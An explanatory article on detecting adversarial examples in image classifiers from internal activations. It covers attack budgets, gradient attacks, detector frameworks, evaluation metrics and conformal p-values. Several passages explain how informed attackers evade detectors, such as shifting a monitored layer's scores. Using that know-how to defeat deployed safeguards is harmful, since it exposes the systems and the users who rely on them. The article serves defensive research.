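# Detecting adversarial examples from a network's internal activations: how prototype-based rejection works and what it costs to run

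## Adversarial examples and the option to reject an input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the usual illustration, a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network gives the new picture a different label, often with high confidence. Some defences leave the network unchanged and add a detector. The detector compares the network's internal response to an input with its responses to training data, and rejects the input if the response looks out of place. Many such detectors store thousands of examples and check every new input against them, which takes memory and time. Reducing these demands is only worthwhile if the detector stops attacks.

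Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would push an image into a chosen wrong class, and got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label a random selection of photographs "ostrich". The effect depends on how the change is chosen, not just on its size. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a digit classifier still got 51% right. Carefully chosen changes with roughly a sixteenth of the noise's spread caused it to get every digit wrong.

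Most of the evidence on detectors comes from three image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object such as trucks and aeroplanes. ImageNet is closer to ordinary photography, and its common version has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes. Most results still come from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and similar small-image tasks. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026), for example, runs most of its adversarial tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. MNIST is a particularly poor guide, since Carlini and Wagner (2017) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that some defences made attacks a little harder on MNIST but did almost nothing on CIFAR-10.

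### From pixels to activations

A neural network classifier is a chain of layers. An image enters as a list of numbers (784 of them for an MNIST digit), and each layer turns the list it receives into a new list. In a simple network, layer i computes

hᵢ = ReLU(Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where hᵢ₋₁ is the previous layer's output, Aᵢ is a grid of weights, bᵢ is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights and offsets. Take the input (0.2, 0.6) and a layer with two units and no offsets. The first unit has weights 1 and −1, so it computes −0.4, which becomes 0. The second has weights 2 and 1, so it computes 1.0. The resulting list, (0, 1.0), is the layer's activations, also known as its representation of the input.

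Real layers are bigger. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) uses a CIFAR-10 network whose last hidden layer has 512 units, so every image becomes a point in 512-dimensional space. We can then measure how far a new image's point is from those of the training images. The final layer outputs one score per class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score.

### How large a change the attacker may make

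The perturbation budget, written ε, sets how much "slightly changed" allows. It is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, and its value is meaningful only if the distance used to measure the change is also stated. The two most common distances are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, and ℓ2, the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

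Suppose an image has four pixels with values between 0 and 1. If an attacker moves each pixel up or down by 0.03, the change is 0.03 in ℓ∞ and √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06 in ℓ2. If the attacker instead moves only one pixel, by 0.06, the change is 0.06 in both norms. Both attacks are within an ℓ2 budget of 0.06, but only the first is within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03.

Common budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 (about 0.031) in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. For ImageNet, a common choice is 4/255 in ℓ∞. The two CIFAR-10 budgets describe attackers of different strengths. A 32 by 32 colour image contains 3,072 numbers, and shifting each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget.

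The same arithmetic helps explain why tiny changes work. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a single unit with n inputs and weights of average size m. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the unit's sum grows by εmn. With 3,072 inputs, weights of average size 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the sum grows by about 9.6, even though each input moves by only about 0.031. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

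Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies this idea to a whole network. It computes the gradient of the network's loss J, which shows how the loss responds to each pixel, and takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Most later attacks repeat the step many times at a smaller size, bringing the image back within the budget and the valid pixel range after each one. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), and it is the attack most often used to test detectors. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one.

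A perturbation budget is an imperfect proxy for the requirement that the picture still shows the same thing. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested people on the attacked CIFAR-10 images that its best network got wrong, and found that people also got many of them wrong. Part of the remaining error at the usual budget therefore doesn't reflect a flaw in the network.

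### Classifying correctly or refusing

One response to adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it to label the attacked inputs correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version to cut a network's error on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The method has improved considerably since. The most robust CIFAR-10 model compared in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% under a standard set of attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy is still 5.9 percentage points below that of the best ordinary model, and the developer has to generate attacks throughout training.

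A system with a reject option may decline to classify an input, so it does not have to recover the right label from a manipulated picture, and the original classifier (the undefended network) can stay unchanged. The usual rule takes one score per class and rejects the input if the highest score is below a rejection threshold θ. With θ = 0.6, an input with scores of 0.08, 0.91 and 0.03 is assigned to the second class, while one with scores of 0.30, 0.41 and 0.12 is rejected. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, 2023) gives an equivalent rule, which treats rejection as one more class whose score is always θ and picks the class with the highest score.

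The usefulness of rejecting an input depends on what the system does next. A content-moderation service can send the image to a human reviewer. A machine that steers by camera can fall back on another sensor or slow down. A login system can block the request and ask for a password. Each of these responses has drawbacks, and since attacks are usually rare, most of the inputs that trigger them come from honest users. If a service receives a million ordinary images and a hundred attacked ones a day, a detector that rejects 5% of the ordinary images and 95% of the attacked ones sends 50,095 images for review, of which 95 are attacks.

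### What the attacker knows

An unaware attacker targets the undefended network without knowing that a detector exists. An informed attacker knows about the detector and designs the attack to pass it, which papers also call an adaptive attack. The attack is white-box if the attacker also knows the parameters of both the network and the detector. Carlini and Wagner add an intermediate case, in which the attacker knows the type of detector but not its parameters. This attacker can train a substitute detector on similar data and attack that instead. Adversarial examples that fool the substitute often fool the real detector too.

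Crecchi and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who is unaware of the defence, whereas the term often describes an attacker who can query a system but not look inside it.

The unaware attacker optimises only for a wrong label, so the resulting input's activations may fall in a region with no training data, which is what a detector is designed to flag. The informed attacker also optimises for an unremarkable detector score. Carlini and Wagner regard the unaware attack as the minimum that any defence should withstand, so withstanding it is weak evidence of security.

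### Measuring a detector

The false rejection rate is the share of unaltered inputs that the detector refuses. The designer sets it by moving the threshold until the detector refuses the desired share of clean data. Crecchi and colleagues accept 10%. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) is much stricter and lets the detector refuse at most 1% of the clean inputs that the classifier gets right. A detection rate is of very little use without the false rejection rate. Carlini and Wagner tested detectors trained on examples of attacks and found that, on CIFAR-10, catching 70% of attacked images meant refusing 40% of clean ones.

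Accuracy under attack is the share of attacked inputs that the system either rejects or classifies correctly. If 1,000 attacked images produce 300 correct labels, 450 rejections and 250 wrong labels, accuracy under attack is 75%. Researchers often plot it against the attack budget ε. Sotgiu explains that the curve should fall to zero as ε grows, because an attacker with no limit can replace the image with one from another class. If accuracy stays high at very large budgets, the attack has probably failed to find good solutions, and the result overstates how robust the defence is.

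Under this way of counting, refusing a clean image is an error, but refusing the same image after a minute change is a success. *GAT* (2019) states this convention outright. A detector that refuses everything would score 100% under attack. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, prevents this with a stricter definition. The system succeeds on an image only if it labels the clean version correctly and, for every possible change within ε, either refuses or gives the correct label. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) treats clean and minutely changed images more consistently by counting a refusal as an error whenever the change is at most a chosen fraction α of ε. At α = 0, only refusals of clean inputs count as errors, and at α = 1, every refusal within ε does. Plotting the result against α shows how much it depends on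 that choice.

Papers on detection often report two other numbers. The first is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the share of attacked inputs caught against the share of clean inputs refused as the threshold moves from lenient to strict. This area equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked input as more anomalous than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The second number is the detection rate at one fixed threshold, commonly the one that lets 95% of clean inputs pass.

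The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same detector. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector for models that match images with text. A reduced version of it reached an area of 94.7% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, but it caught only 74.1% of them when the threshold let 95% of clean images pass. The area averages over every threshold, including ones that reject far too many clean images to be usable.

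Neither number measures accuracy under attack, even when both are high. A detection score is computed on a fixed set of attacked images, whereas accuracy under attack, properly measured, counts an image as correct only if no permitted change to it both fools the classifier and evades the detector. Suppose ten attack methods all fool the classifier on every image, and a detector catches 95% of the results of each, with independent misses. An attacker who tries all ten evades the detector on 1 − 0.95¹⁰ of the images, or about 40%. The detection rate is 95%, but accuracy under attack is only about 60%, even without the attacker adapting the attacks to the detector.

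Detectors perform worse when attacks are designed to evade them as well as fool the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the full version of the vision-language detector reached an area under the ROC curve of 98.9% against PGD attacks aimed only at the classifier. In a separate comparison on the same dataset, where PGD also took the detector into account, the figure was 82.4%. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked a simple distance-based detector directly on CIFAR-10, it accepted every successful adversarial example. Its area under the ROC curve fell to 0.55%, meaning that it rated the attacked images as more normal than almost all of the clean ones.

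## The assumption and the structure the detectors share

Detectors that reject unusual activations rely on what Crecchi and colleagues call the manifold hypothesis. A manifold is a surface with few dimensions inside a space with many, like a crumpled sheet of paper in a room. The hypothesis is that natural images lie on or near such a surface and adversarial examples lie off it. For a detector to work, natural inputs must also fill a limited region of activation space, and a successful attack must leave that region at some layer. The region must be identifiable from the training data, and an attacker who tries to stay inside it at every layer must exhaust the attack budget before succeeding.

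### Why attacks should look out of place

The idea of a limited region has the best support. There are about 10²³⁶ ways to colour the 784 pixels of a digit image black or white, and nearly all of them look like static. Meng (2017) points out in *MagNet* that the process that generates handwritten digits rarely produces a picture of a tiger. Each layer computes a fixed function of the image, so a limited set of images can only produce a limited set of activations. It would be evidence against the idea if new clean images landed as far from the training data as random noise does.

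Researchers have proposed two explanations for why an attack would leave the region. Szegedy and colleagues speculated that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" so improbable that they almost never turn up in test data, yet so densely scattered that one lies near almost every image. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) also describes a geometric explanation by Tanay and Griffin, in which a class boundary may run close to the surface of natural data, at a slight tilt to it. A short step off the surface then crosses the boundary, most easily in a direction in which natural images hardly vary.

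The way activations change between layers is another reason to expect attacked images to leave the region. An attacked photograph of a cat is almost identical to the original, so the early layers respond much as they would to a cat, but the last layer has to produce "dog". Somewhere in between, the activations must change from cat-like to dog-like, which is unusual for a natural picture, although networks also misclassify untouched images. Attacked images tend to leave the region but don't always do so. *Fortified Networks* (Lamb, Binas and colleagues, 2018) cites two earlier papers that found adversarial examples on the data manifold itself.

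Lamb and colleagues also recommend monitoring several layers, because depth can both help and hinder detection. They expect off-manifold points to be easier to spot in deeper layers, where the region of natural data becomes flatter. But the disturbance in earlier layers may already have made the signal look normal by the time it reaches a deep layer. A detector that reads only the final class probabilities, for instance, can pick up only odd combinations of them.

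It is less certain that the training data map the region well enough. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which cover a 512-dimensional space sparsely, though much less so if the data occupy only a few dimensions. *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2019) used t-SNE, a method that reduces points to a few dimensions while keeping neighbours together. On MNIST, a map learned from natural digits alone could not separate them from attacked ones, so the detector's training had to include attacked digits. In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) doubt that simple bell-shaped distributions describe intermediate layers, where activations are never negative and can form several clusters. For any particular detector, the map has failed if attacked images lie as close to the training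 data as new clean images do.

The weakest claim is that an attacker cannot make an adversarial image look normal at every layer. The argument is that each monitored layer adds a condition, and the same small pixel changes must satisfy them all while also changing the label. But a CIFAR-10 image gives the attacker 3,072 numbers to adjust, and a detector on a few layers imposes only a few conditions. One successful attack within the limit on pixel changes refutes the claim for that image and detector. Carlini and Wagner produced such attacks, with changes too small to see, against Metzen and colleagues' detector, which had caught 99% of simple attacks. Meng concedes that some adversarial examples must exist against any classifier and defence that together fall short of human judgement.

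### Unusual images and well-placed attacks

An input can be anomalous without being adversarial. Suppose a network trained on ordinary photographs of cats, dogs and trucks is given a photo of a hairless cat in a knitted jumper. Nobody has tampered with the photo, and the network may well label it correctly, but its activations lie far from those of the training cats, so a distance-based detector will reject it. Raising the detector's distance threshold enough to accept the photo would also let through every attacked image whose activations lie equally far from the training examples.

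The opposite problem occurs when an attacked image of a cat has activations in the middle of those from training images of dogs, so nothing about it is anomalous at the layer the detector uses. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) describes a detector that estimates how densely training examples surround an input in the last hidden layer. Because this density score misses some attacks, the detector adds a second score for how uncertain the network is. Together, the two scores reached an area under the ROC curve of 92.6%.

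Raghuram and colleagues argue that an attack makes a minimal change to a valid image, so the result need not be anomalous relative to the data as a whole. They hypothesize that when an attack makes a network classify an image of a cat as a dog, the image is typical of cats but anomalous among the images that the network classifies as dogs. If they are right, a detector should compare an input with each class separately.

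### Layer detectors, a combiner and an output rule

Crecchi and colleagues describe a detector as three parts attached to an already trained network. The designer chooses k layers to monitor. At each chosen layer j, a layer detector φⱼ takes the activations zⱼ and outputs one score for each of the c classes, which reflects how well the input fits that class. The combiner σ merges the k lists of scores into a single list o. The output rule ω then appends the threshold θ as the score for "reject", as in Sotgiu's rule:

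ω(y, o, θ) = [o + αy ; θ]

Here y is the network's own list of class scores, and α sets how much weight they get. Crecchi and colleagues set α to zero for the defences they analyse, so the result depends on the network's activations but not on its label. The framework also allows a combiner that outputs a single anomaly score instead of class scores, in which case the label has to come from the network.

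The invented scores below illustrate the framework on a clean photograph of a cat and an attacked copy that the network labels "dog". The combiner here averages the scores across layers, whereas real ones are usually trained. Scores for one layer need not add up to 1, since an input may resemble none of the classes.

| | Clean: cat | Clean: dog | Clean: truck | Attacked: cat | Attacked: dog | Attacked: truck |
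|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Layer 2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Layer 3 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

To set the threshold, the designer runs clean images through the same steps and notes each one's highest average. Suppose ten of them give 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.81, 0.77, 0.70 and 0.52. A threshold of 0.60 rejects one of the ten, a false rejection rate of 10%. In practice the designer needs far more than ten images, preferably ones the detector was not trained on. Training images tend to score higher than new ones, so a threshold based on them would reject more clean images than planned.

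With θ = 0.60, the clean image's final scores are 0.78, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.60, so the system classifies it as a cat. The attacked image's scores are 0.32, 0.50, 0.06 and 0.60, so the system rejects it. A detector that used only layer 3 would have accepted it as a dog with a score of 0.80. The cat in the jumper might score 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 for "cat" at the three layers. Its average is also 0.50, so the system rejects it too.

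An informed attacker would target layer 2. Raising the dog score there from 0.40 to 0.75 lifts the average to about 0.62, and the attacked image passes.

### What fills the slots

In some detectors, φ is itself a trained neural network. Metzen and colleagues froze a CIFAR-10 classifier, made an attacked copy of every training image, and trained a small branch at one layer to tell the copies from the originals. A branch trained on one attack also caught similar and weaker attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), however, reports that a detector network separate from the classifier, trained on attacks with one value of ε, missed attacks with another, especially a smaller one. In *DLA*, Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) feed the activations of a network's dense layers, where every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer, into a second network trained on attack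 examples. They applied this to images, text and audio.

Other detectors use autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a simpler internal form. An autoencoder trained on natural data should reproduce natural inputs well and others badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. Some theory supports this for denoising autoencoders, which learn to remove added noise. Lamb and colleagues explain that an ideal denoising autoencoder moves its input towards regions where the data are denser, at least for small amounts of noise. Far from the data it may not, because few training inputs fall there.

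Meng's MagNet applies autoencoders to the image itself and does not use the hidden layers. It rejects images with a large reconstruction error and passes the rest through another autoencoder before classifying them. For nine of ten attacks, it classified more than 99% of attacked MNIST digits correctly when attackers did not know the defence's parameters, but a strong attack reduced accuracy to zero when they did. Choosing at random among several autoencoders restored accuracy to 80% against an attacker who could not predict the choice, but *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) then disputed the defence's robustness.

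Lamb and colleagues put the autoencoders between the network's layers instead. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.03, this gave 81.80% accuracy, compared with 79.77% for an autoencoder on the input and 79.34% for adversarial training alone. The gain is small and the attack takes only one step, so the result is weak evidence that autoencoders work better on hidden layers. Their method also retrains the whole network, so it only partly fits a framework meant for unmodified classifiers.

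The remaining detectors compare activations with training data more directly. Neural Rejection and Deep Neural Rejection use support vector machines, classifiers that compare an input with selected training examples. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors looks up the closest training examples, local intrinsic dimensionality estimates how the distances to neighbours grow, and the Mahalanobis detector measures the distance to the centre of each class. Every detector's output rule is a threshold, so the table omits it.

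| Detector | Layer detector φ | Combiner σ | Trains on attack examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Rejection | Support vector machine, last hidden layer | None | No |
| Deep Neural Rejection | Support vector machine at several layers | Support vector machine | No |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | Nearest training examples at each layer | Statistical test | No |
| *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* | Density at last hidden layer, plus network uncertainty | Logistic regression | Yes, to combine the two scores |
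| *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* | t-SNE map and density at several layers | Support vector machine | Yes |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Dimension estimate at each layer | Logistic regression | Yes |
| Mahalanobis detector | Distance to nearest class centre at each layer | Logistic regression | Yes |
| Metzen and colleagues | Trained branch at one layer | None | Yes |
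| Sperl and colleagues | None, activations go straight to the combiner | Trained network | Yes |
| Meng | Autoencoder on the input | None | No |
| Lamb and colleagues | Autoencoders on hidden layers | None | Yes |

The last column differs from Crecchi and colleagues' published table in three places. They list MagNet as needing attack examples, but Meng trained it on normal images only. They list Fortified Networks as not needing them, although its training objective includes attacked inputs. They also treat the density detector as a density score alone, omitting its logistic regression, a weighted sum fitted to clean and attacked examples. Whether a detector needs attack examples matters because one fitted to known attacks may not detect new ones.

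### A framework built on statistical tests

Raghuram and colleagues propose a rival framework in which the detector computes statistics at each layer, puts them on a common scale, combines them into one score, and compares the score with a threshold set from clean data. It uses no attack examples. For a problem with m classes, each layer produces m + 1 statistics. One measures how unusual the input is among clean inputs that the network gave the same label. Each of the other m measures how unusual it is among clean inputs that truly belong to one particular class.

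Crecchi and colleagues have no separate step for putting layers on a common scale, so a distance of 5 might be ordinary at one layer and extreme at another. Raghuram and colleagues convert each statistic into a p-value, the share of comparable clean inputs whose statistic is at least as large. A p-value of 0.01 then means the same thing at every layer. One way they combine the layers is Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values. This method assumes that the tests are independent, but the layers aren't, since each is computed from the one before. An alternative designed for dependent tests performed about equally well or slightly worse.

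The final score puts their hypothesis about attacks into a formula. If q(ĉ) is the combined p-value for the predicted class ĉ, and q(c) the one for a possible true class c, then

score = log( largest q(c) among the other classes / q(ĉ) )

The attacked cat might have a p-value of 0.01 among images labelled "dog" and 0.40 among true cats, giving a score of log 40, or about 3.7. A clean cat with 0.50 for "cat" and 0.02 for the next-best class scores about −3.2. The cat in the jumper fits no class well, and with 0.01 for both "cat" and the next-best class it scores 0. A threshold of 2 rejects the attacked image and accepts the odd but harmless one, which the averaged scores could not do. An attacked cat that resembles a typical dog at every layer would still pass.

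For inputs that are outside the training distribution but not adversarial, such as photographs of unknown objects, Raghuram and colleagues drop the numerator and use −log q(ĉ). The attacked cat and the cat in the jumper then both score about 4.6. A detector should treat them alike if its purpose is to refuse anything unfamiliar, but not if its purpose is to find attacks.

Their version of the framework uses the classes of an input's nearest neighbours as its statistic. In tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it beat five earlier detectors in almost all cases. But on unfamiliar inputs it did worse than the Mahalanobis detector, which had been trained on examples of outliers. The framework's advantage over Crecchi and colleagues' scheme is that it includes a specific assumption about what an attacked input looks like, which experiments can contradict, although that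 scheme covers more kinds of detector.

### Following signals between layers

Both frameworks start by scoring or measuring each layer separately. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) instead records how signals pass from layer to layer. For each input, it builds a graph whose nodes are the units, or groups of units, with activations above a set level. Edges connect each node to the nodes it feeds in the next layer and carry the network's weights. A graph neural network, in which nodes repeatedly combine information from their neighbours, then estimates from the whole graph the probability that the input is adversarial. For a small CIFAR-10 network, each graph has about 2,330 nodes and 109,000 edges.

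This doesn't fit the φ and σ slots as Crecchi and colleagues define them. One could call the summary of each node φ and the graph network σ, but that φ would not produce class scores, and the combiner would need the network's weights as well as the scores. The difference could matter if, for example, layer 2 responds as it does to dogs seen from the side and layer 3 as it does to dogs seen from the front. Both layers give "dog" a high score, so a combiner that receives only class scores cannot detect the mismatch, but a graph of the connections might reveal it.

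When the detector was trained and tested on the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10, the reported area under the ROC curve was at least 99.45%, and the detector caught 89% to 99% of attacked images while wrongly rejecting 1% of clean ones. Each of these tests used 200 clean images, so 1% is only two images. Ben Hmida and Khan also trained the detector on attacks that use the network's internals and tested it on attacks that don't, and vice versa. Accuracy stayed above 96%, and the percentages vary in steps consistent with about 30 clean and 30 attacked images per test.

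The attacks were also unusually easy to detect. They changed inputs by up to 0.3 in ℓ∞, nearly ten times the common 8/255, and no attacker tried to evade the detector. The results therefore support the idea that large attacks of this kind disturb the flow of signals, but they don't show whether small attacks designed to evade detection do too. The time needed to run the method is unclear too. One passage gives 15 to 25 milliseconds to extract a graph from the CIFAR-10 network, while the measured results list 16 to 21 seconds. Ben Hmida and Khan mention tens of seconds in their discussion and recommend the method for offline work such as auditing, which suggests that the larger figures are correct.

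Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, tested a much smaller graph under harder conditions. Their detector summarises four stages of a network as four nodes and links them by similarity. The attacks had a budget of 8/255 and targeted both the classifier and the detector. Across three datasets, the area under the ROC curve averaged 87.7%, and at a fixed threshold the detector was right 70.8% of the time. On CIFAR-10 alone, the area averaged 91.5%. The two detectors differ in too many ways to attribute the gap in their results to informed attackers alone, but NeuroTrace's near-perfect figures don't show how well it would perform against such attackers.

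Vashagh and Razavi-Far mainly wanted to move a detector from one network to another, and they found that the region of normal activations depends closely on the network. When they attached a trained detector to a new classifier without adapting it, the area fell to 29.9%, which means the detector usually rated attacked images as more normal than clean ones. Adapting the detector raised the area to the 87.7% average, but the adapted detector has to run the old network alongside the new one for every input.

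## Comparing an input with its nearest training examples

The most direct way to check whether an input's activations look normal is to compare them with the closest stored activations from the training examples. Two detectors from 2018 do this. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) checks whether the neighbours' labels match the predicted class. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) ignores the labels and measures how the neighbours' distances are spaced. Both remain common reference points, and *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the baselines for a newer detector.

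### Counting neighbours with the wrong label

If an attacked cat's activations turn from cat-like to dog-like partway through the network, its nearest training examples should be mostly cats at the early layers and mostly dogs at the later ones. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors measures this mixture. After training the network, the developer runs every training image through it and stores the activations at each layer, along with the image's label. For a new input, the detector takes four steps:

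1. It runs the input through the network and records the activations at each layer.
2. At each layer, it finds the k training examples with the most similar activations. It uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size. A hashing method speeds up the search.
3. For each class j, it counts the neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j. This count is the input's nonconformity with class j, written α(x, j).
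4. It compares the count with the counts of clean images that the developer kept out of training, which gives a p-value for each class.

Papernot and McDaniel set k to 75, so each digit gets 75 neighbours at each of their MNIST network's four layers, or 300 in total. The invented counts below are for a clean picture of a 4 and an attacked copy that the network labels 9.

| | Clean: 4s | Clean: 9s | Attacked: 4s | Attacked: 9s | Attacked: other digits |
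|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 66 | 9 | 60 | 12 | 3 |
| Layer 2 | 72 | 3 | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| Layer 3 | 75 | 0 | 15 | 58 | 2 |
| Layer 4 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Total | 288 | 12 | 115 | 175 | 10 |

For the clean picture, 12 neighbours have a label other than "4" and 288 have a label other than "9". For the attacked copy, these counts are 185 and 125, so "9" has the most support, but much less than a clean image's label usually has.

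### Turning the count into a p-value

To judge whether 125 disagreeing neighbours is a lot, the detector needs a calibration set, which consists of labelled clean images that the network never saw in training. For each one, the developer computes the nonconformity with its true label. The p-value of class j for a new input x is then:

pⱼ(x) = (number of calibration counts ≥ α(x, j)) / (number of calibration images)

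Suppose that 210 of 750 calibration images have a count of 12 or more, six have 125 or more, two have 185 or more, and none has 288. The clean picture then gets p-values of 0.28 for "4" and 0 for "9". The attacked copy gets 0.008 for "9" and about 0.003 for "4". The detector predicts the class with the highest p-value and uses that p-value as the prediction's credibility. With a rejection threshold of 0.05, it accepts the clean picture as a 4 and rejects the attacked copy.

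The detector also outputs a confidence, which is 1 minus the second-highest p-value. For the attacked copy this is 99.7%, even though the prediction is wrong. High confidence means only that the other labels fit badly, and the predicted label may fit badly too. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2007) gives a real example in which a classifier took a handwritten 6 for a 4 with 98.93% confidence but only 1.43% credibility.

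The idea of rejecting inputs based on credibility predates research on adversarial examples. *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility* (Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk, 1999) proposed rejecting predictions with low credibility and raising the threshold where mistakes have serious consequences. In a test on 100 digits, its classifier made three mistakes, each with a confidence of at least 95% and a credibility below 5%.

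These p-values come from conformal prediction, a method for attaching error rates to the output of almost any predictor. According to *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007), any function that scores how different an example is from earlier ones can serve as the nonconformity measure. With a poor measure, the p-values are still valid, but attacked inputs get p-values much like those of clean ones. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard formula, which adds 1 to both the count and the number of calibration images. For an input from the same distribution as the calibration data, the chance of a p-value at or below t is then at most t. Papernot and McDaniel leave out the added 1, which makes little difference with 750 calibration images.

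With a threshold of 0.05, the detector should therefore reject at most about 5% of clean images, and the designer can set this limit without seeing an attack. But the limit holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Bates and colleagues point out that someone with an unlucky set may get a higher error rate on every later batch. With 750 calibration images, the actual false rejection rate at this threshold could easily be a percentage point above the target.

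The limit also doesn't apply to attacked inputs, because an attacker chooses them instead of drawing them from the calibration distribution. A detector could give every attacked image a credibility of 1 and still satisfy the limit.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, rebuilt the detector for MNIST and measured how much a threshold reduces accuracy on clean images. About 55% of clean test digits had a credibility of 0.9 or more, compared with the 10% expected if p-values were evenly spread. This is probably because many clean digits have no disagreeing neighbours, which gives them a p-value of 1. Even so, a threshold of 0.1 cut accuracy on clean digits from 98.83% to 91.15%. They add that the other two image sets that Papernot and McDaniel used contain more clean images with low credibility, so a threshold would reduce accuracy more there.

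### What Deep k-Nearest Neighbors caught and missed

Papernot and McDaniel tested the detector on MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), and GTSRB (traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes). They used 750 calibration images for each digit set and 850 for the traffic signs, all taken from the test data. When they used the detector's labels instead of the network's, accuracy on clean images changed very little, from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN, and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB.

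The three attacks were the fast gradient sign method; the basic iterative method, which repeats the fast gradient sign step at a smaller size; and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a wrong label. The table gives the share of attacked images that got the correct label.

| Images | Attack | Network alone | Deep k-Nearest Neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
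| MNIST | Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | Basic iterative, ε = 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | Basic iterative, ε = 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.1 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| Traffic signs | Basic iterative, ε = 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
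| Traffic signs | Carlini-Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

These figures don't include rejection, which would raise accuracy under attack. They show how often the label favoured by the neighbours overrides the network's answer. Suppose a weaker attack on the 4 in the example had left 35 neighbours labelled "4" and 40 labelled "9" at layer 4. The totals would be 150 for "4" and 140 for "9", so the detector would correctly return "4" even though the network still answered "9".

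The detector probably did so well on the Carlini-Wagner attack because, in the version that Papernot and McDaniel ran, the attack only has to make the wrong class win narrowly. The iterative attack keeps changing the image until it has taken all its steps. In Ma and colleagues' tests on SVHN, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed images by an average ℓ2 distance of 0.59, compared with 5.53 for a fixed-length iterative attack. Papernot and McDaniel found that the neighbours of Carlini-Wagner images agreed less often with the network's wrong label. They suspect that the iterative attack gives images some real characteristics of the wrong class.

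The paper reports that credibility is low for most attacked images whose true label the detector fails to recover. On the traffic signs, most attacked images scored below 0.5, while the network often gave its wrong labels a probability above 0.9. But rejecting every image that scores below 0.5 could also reject up to half of all clean images. The paper shows credibility as histograms and doesn't give the share of attacks caught at a fixed false rejection rate, so its results can't be compared directly with those of other detectors.

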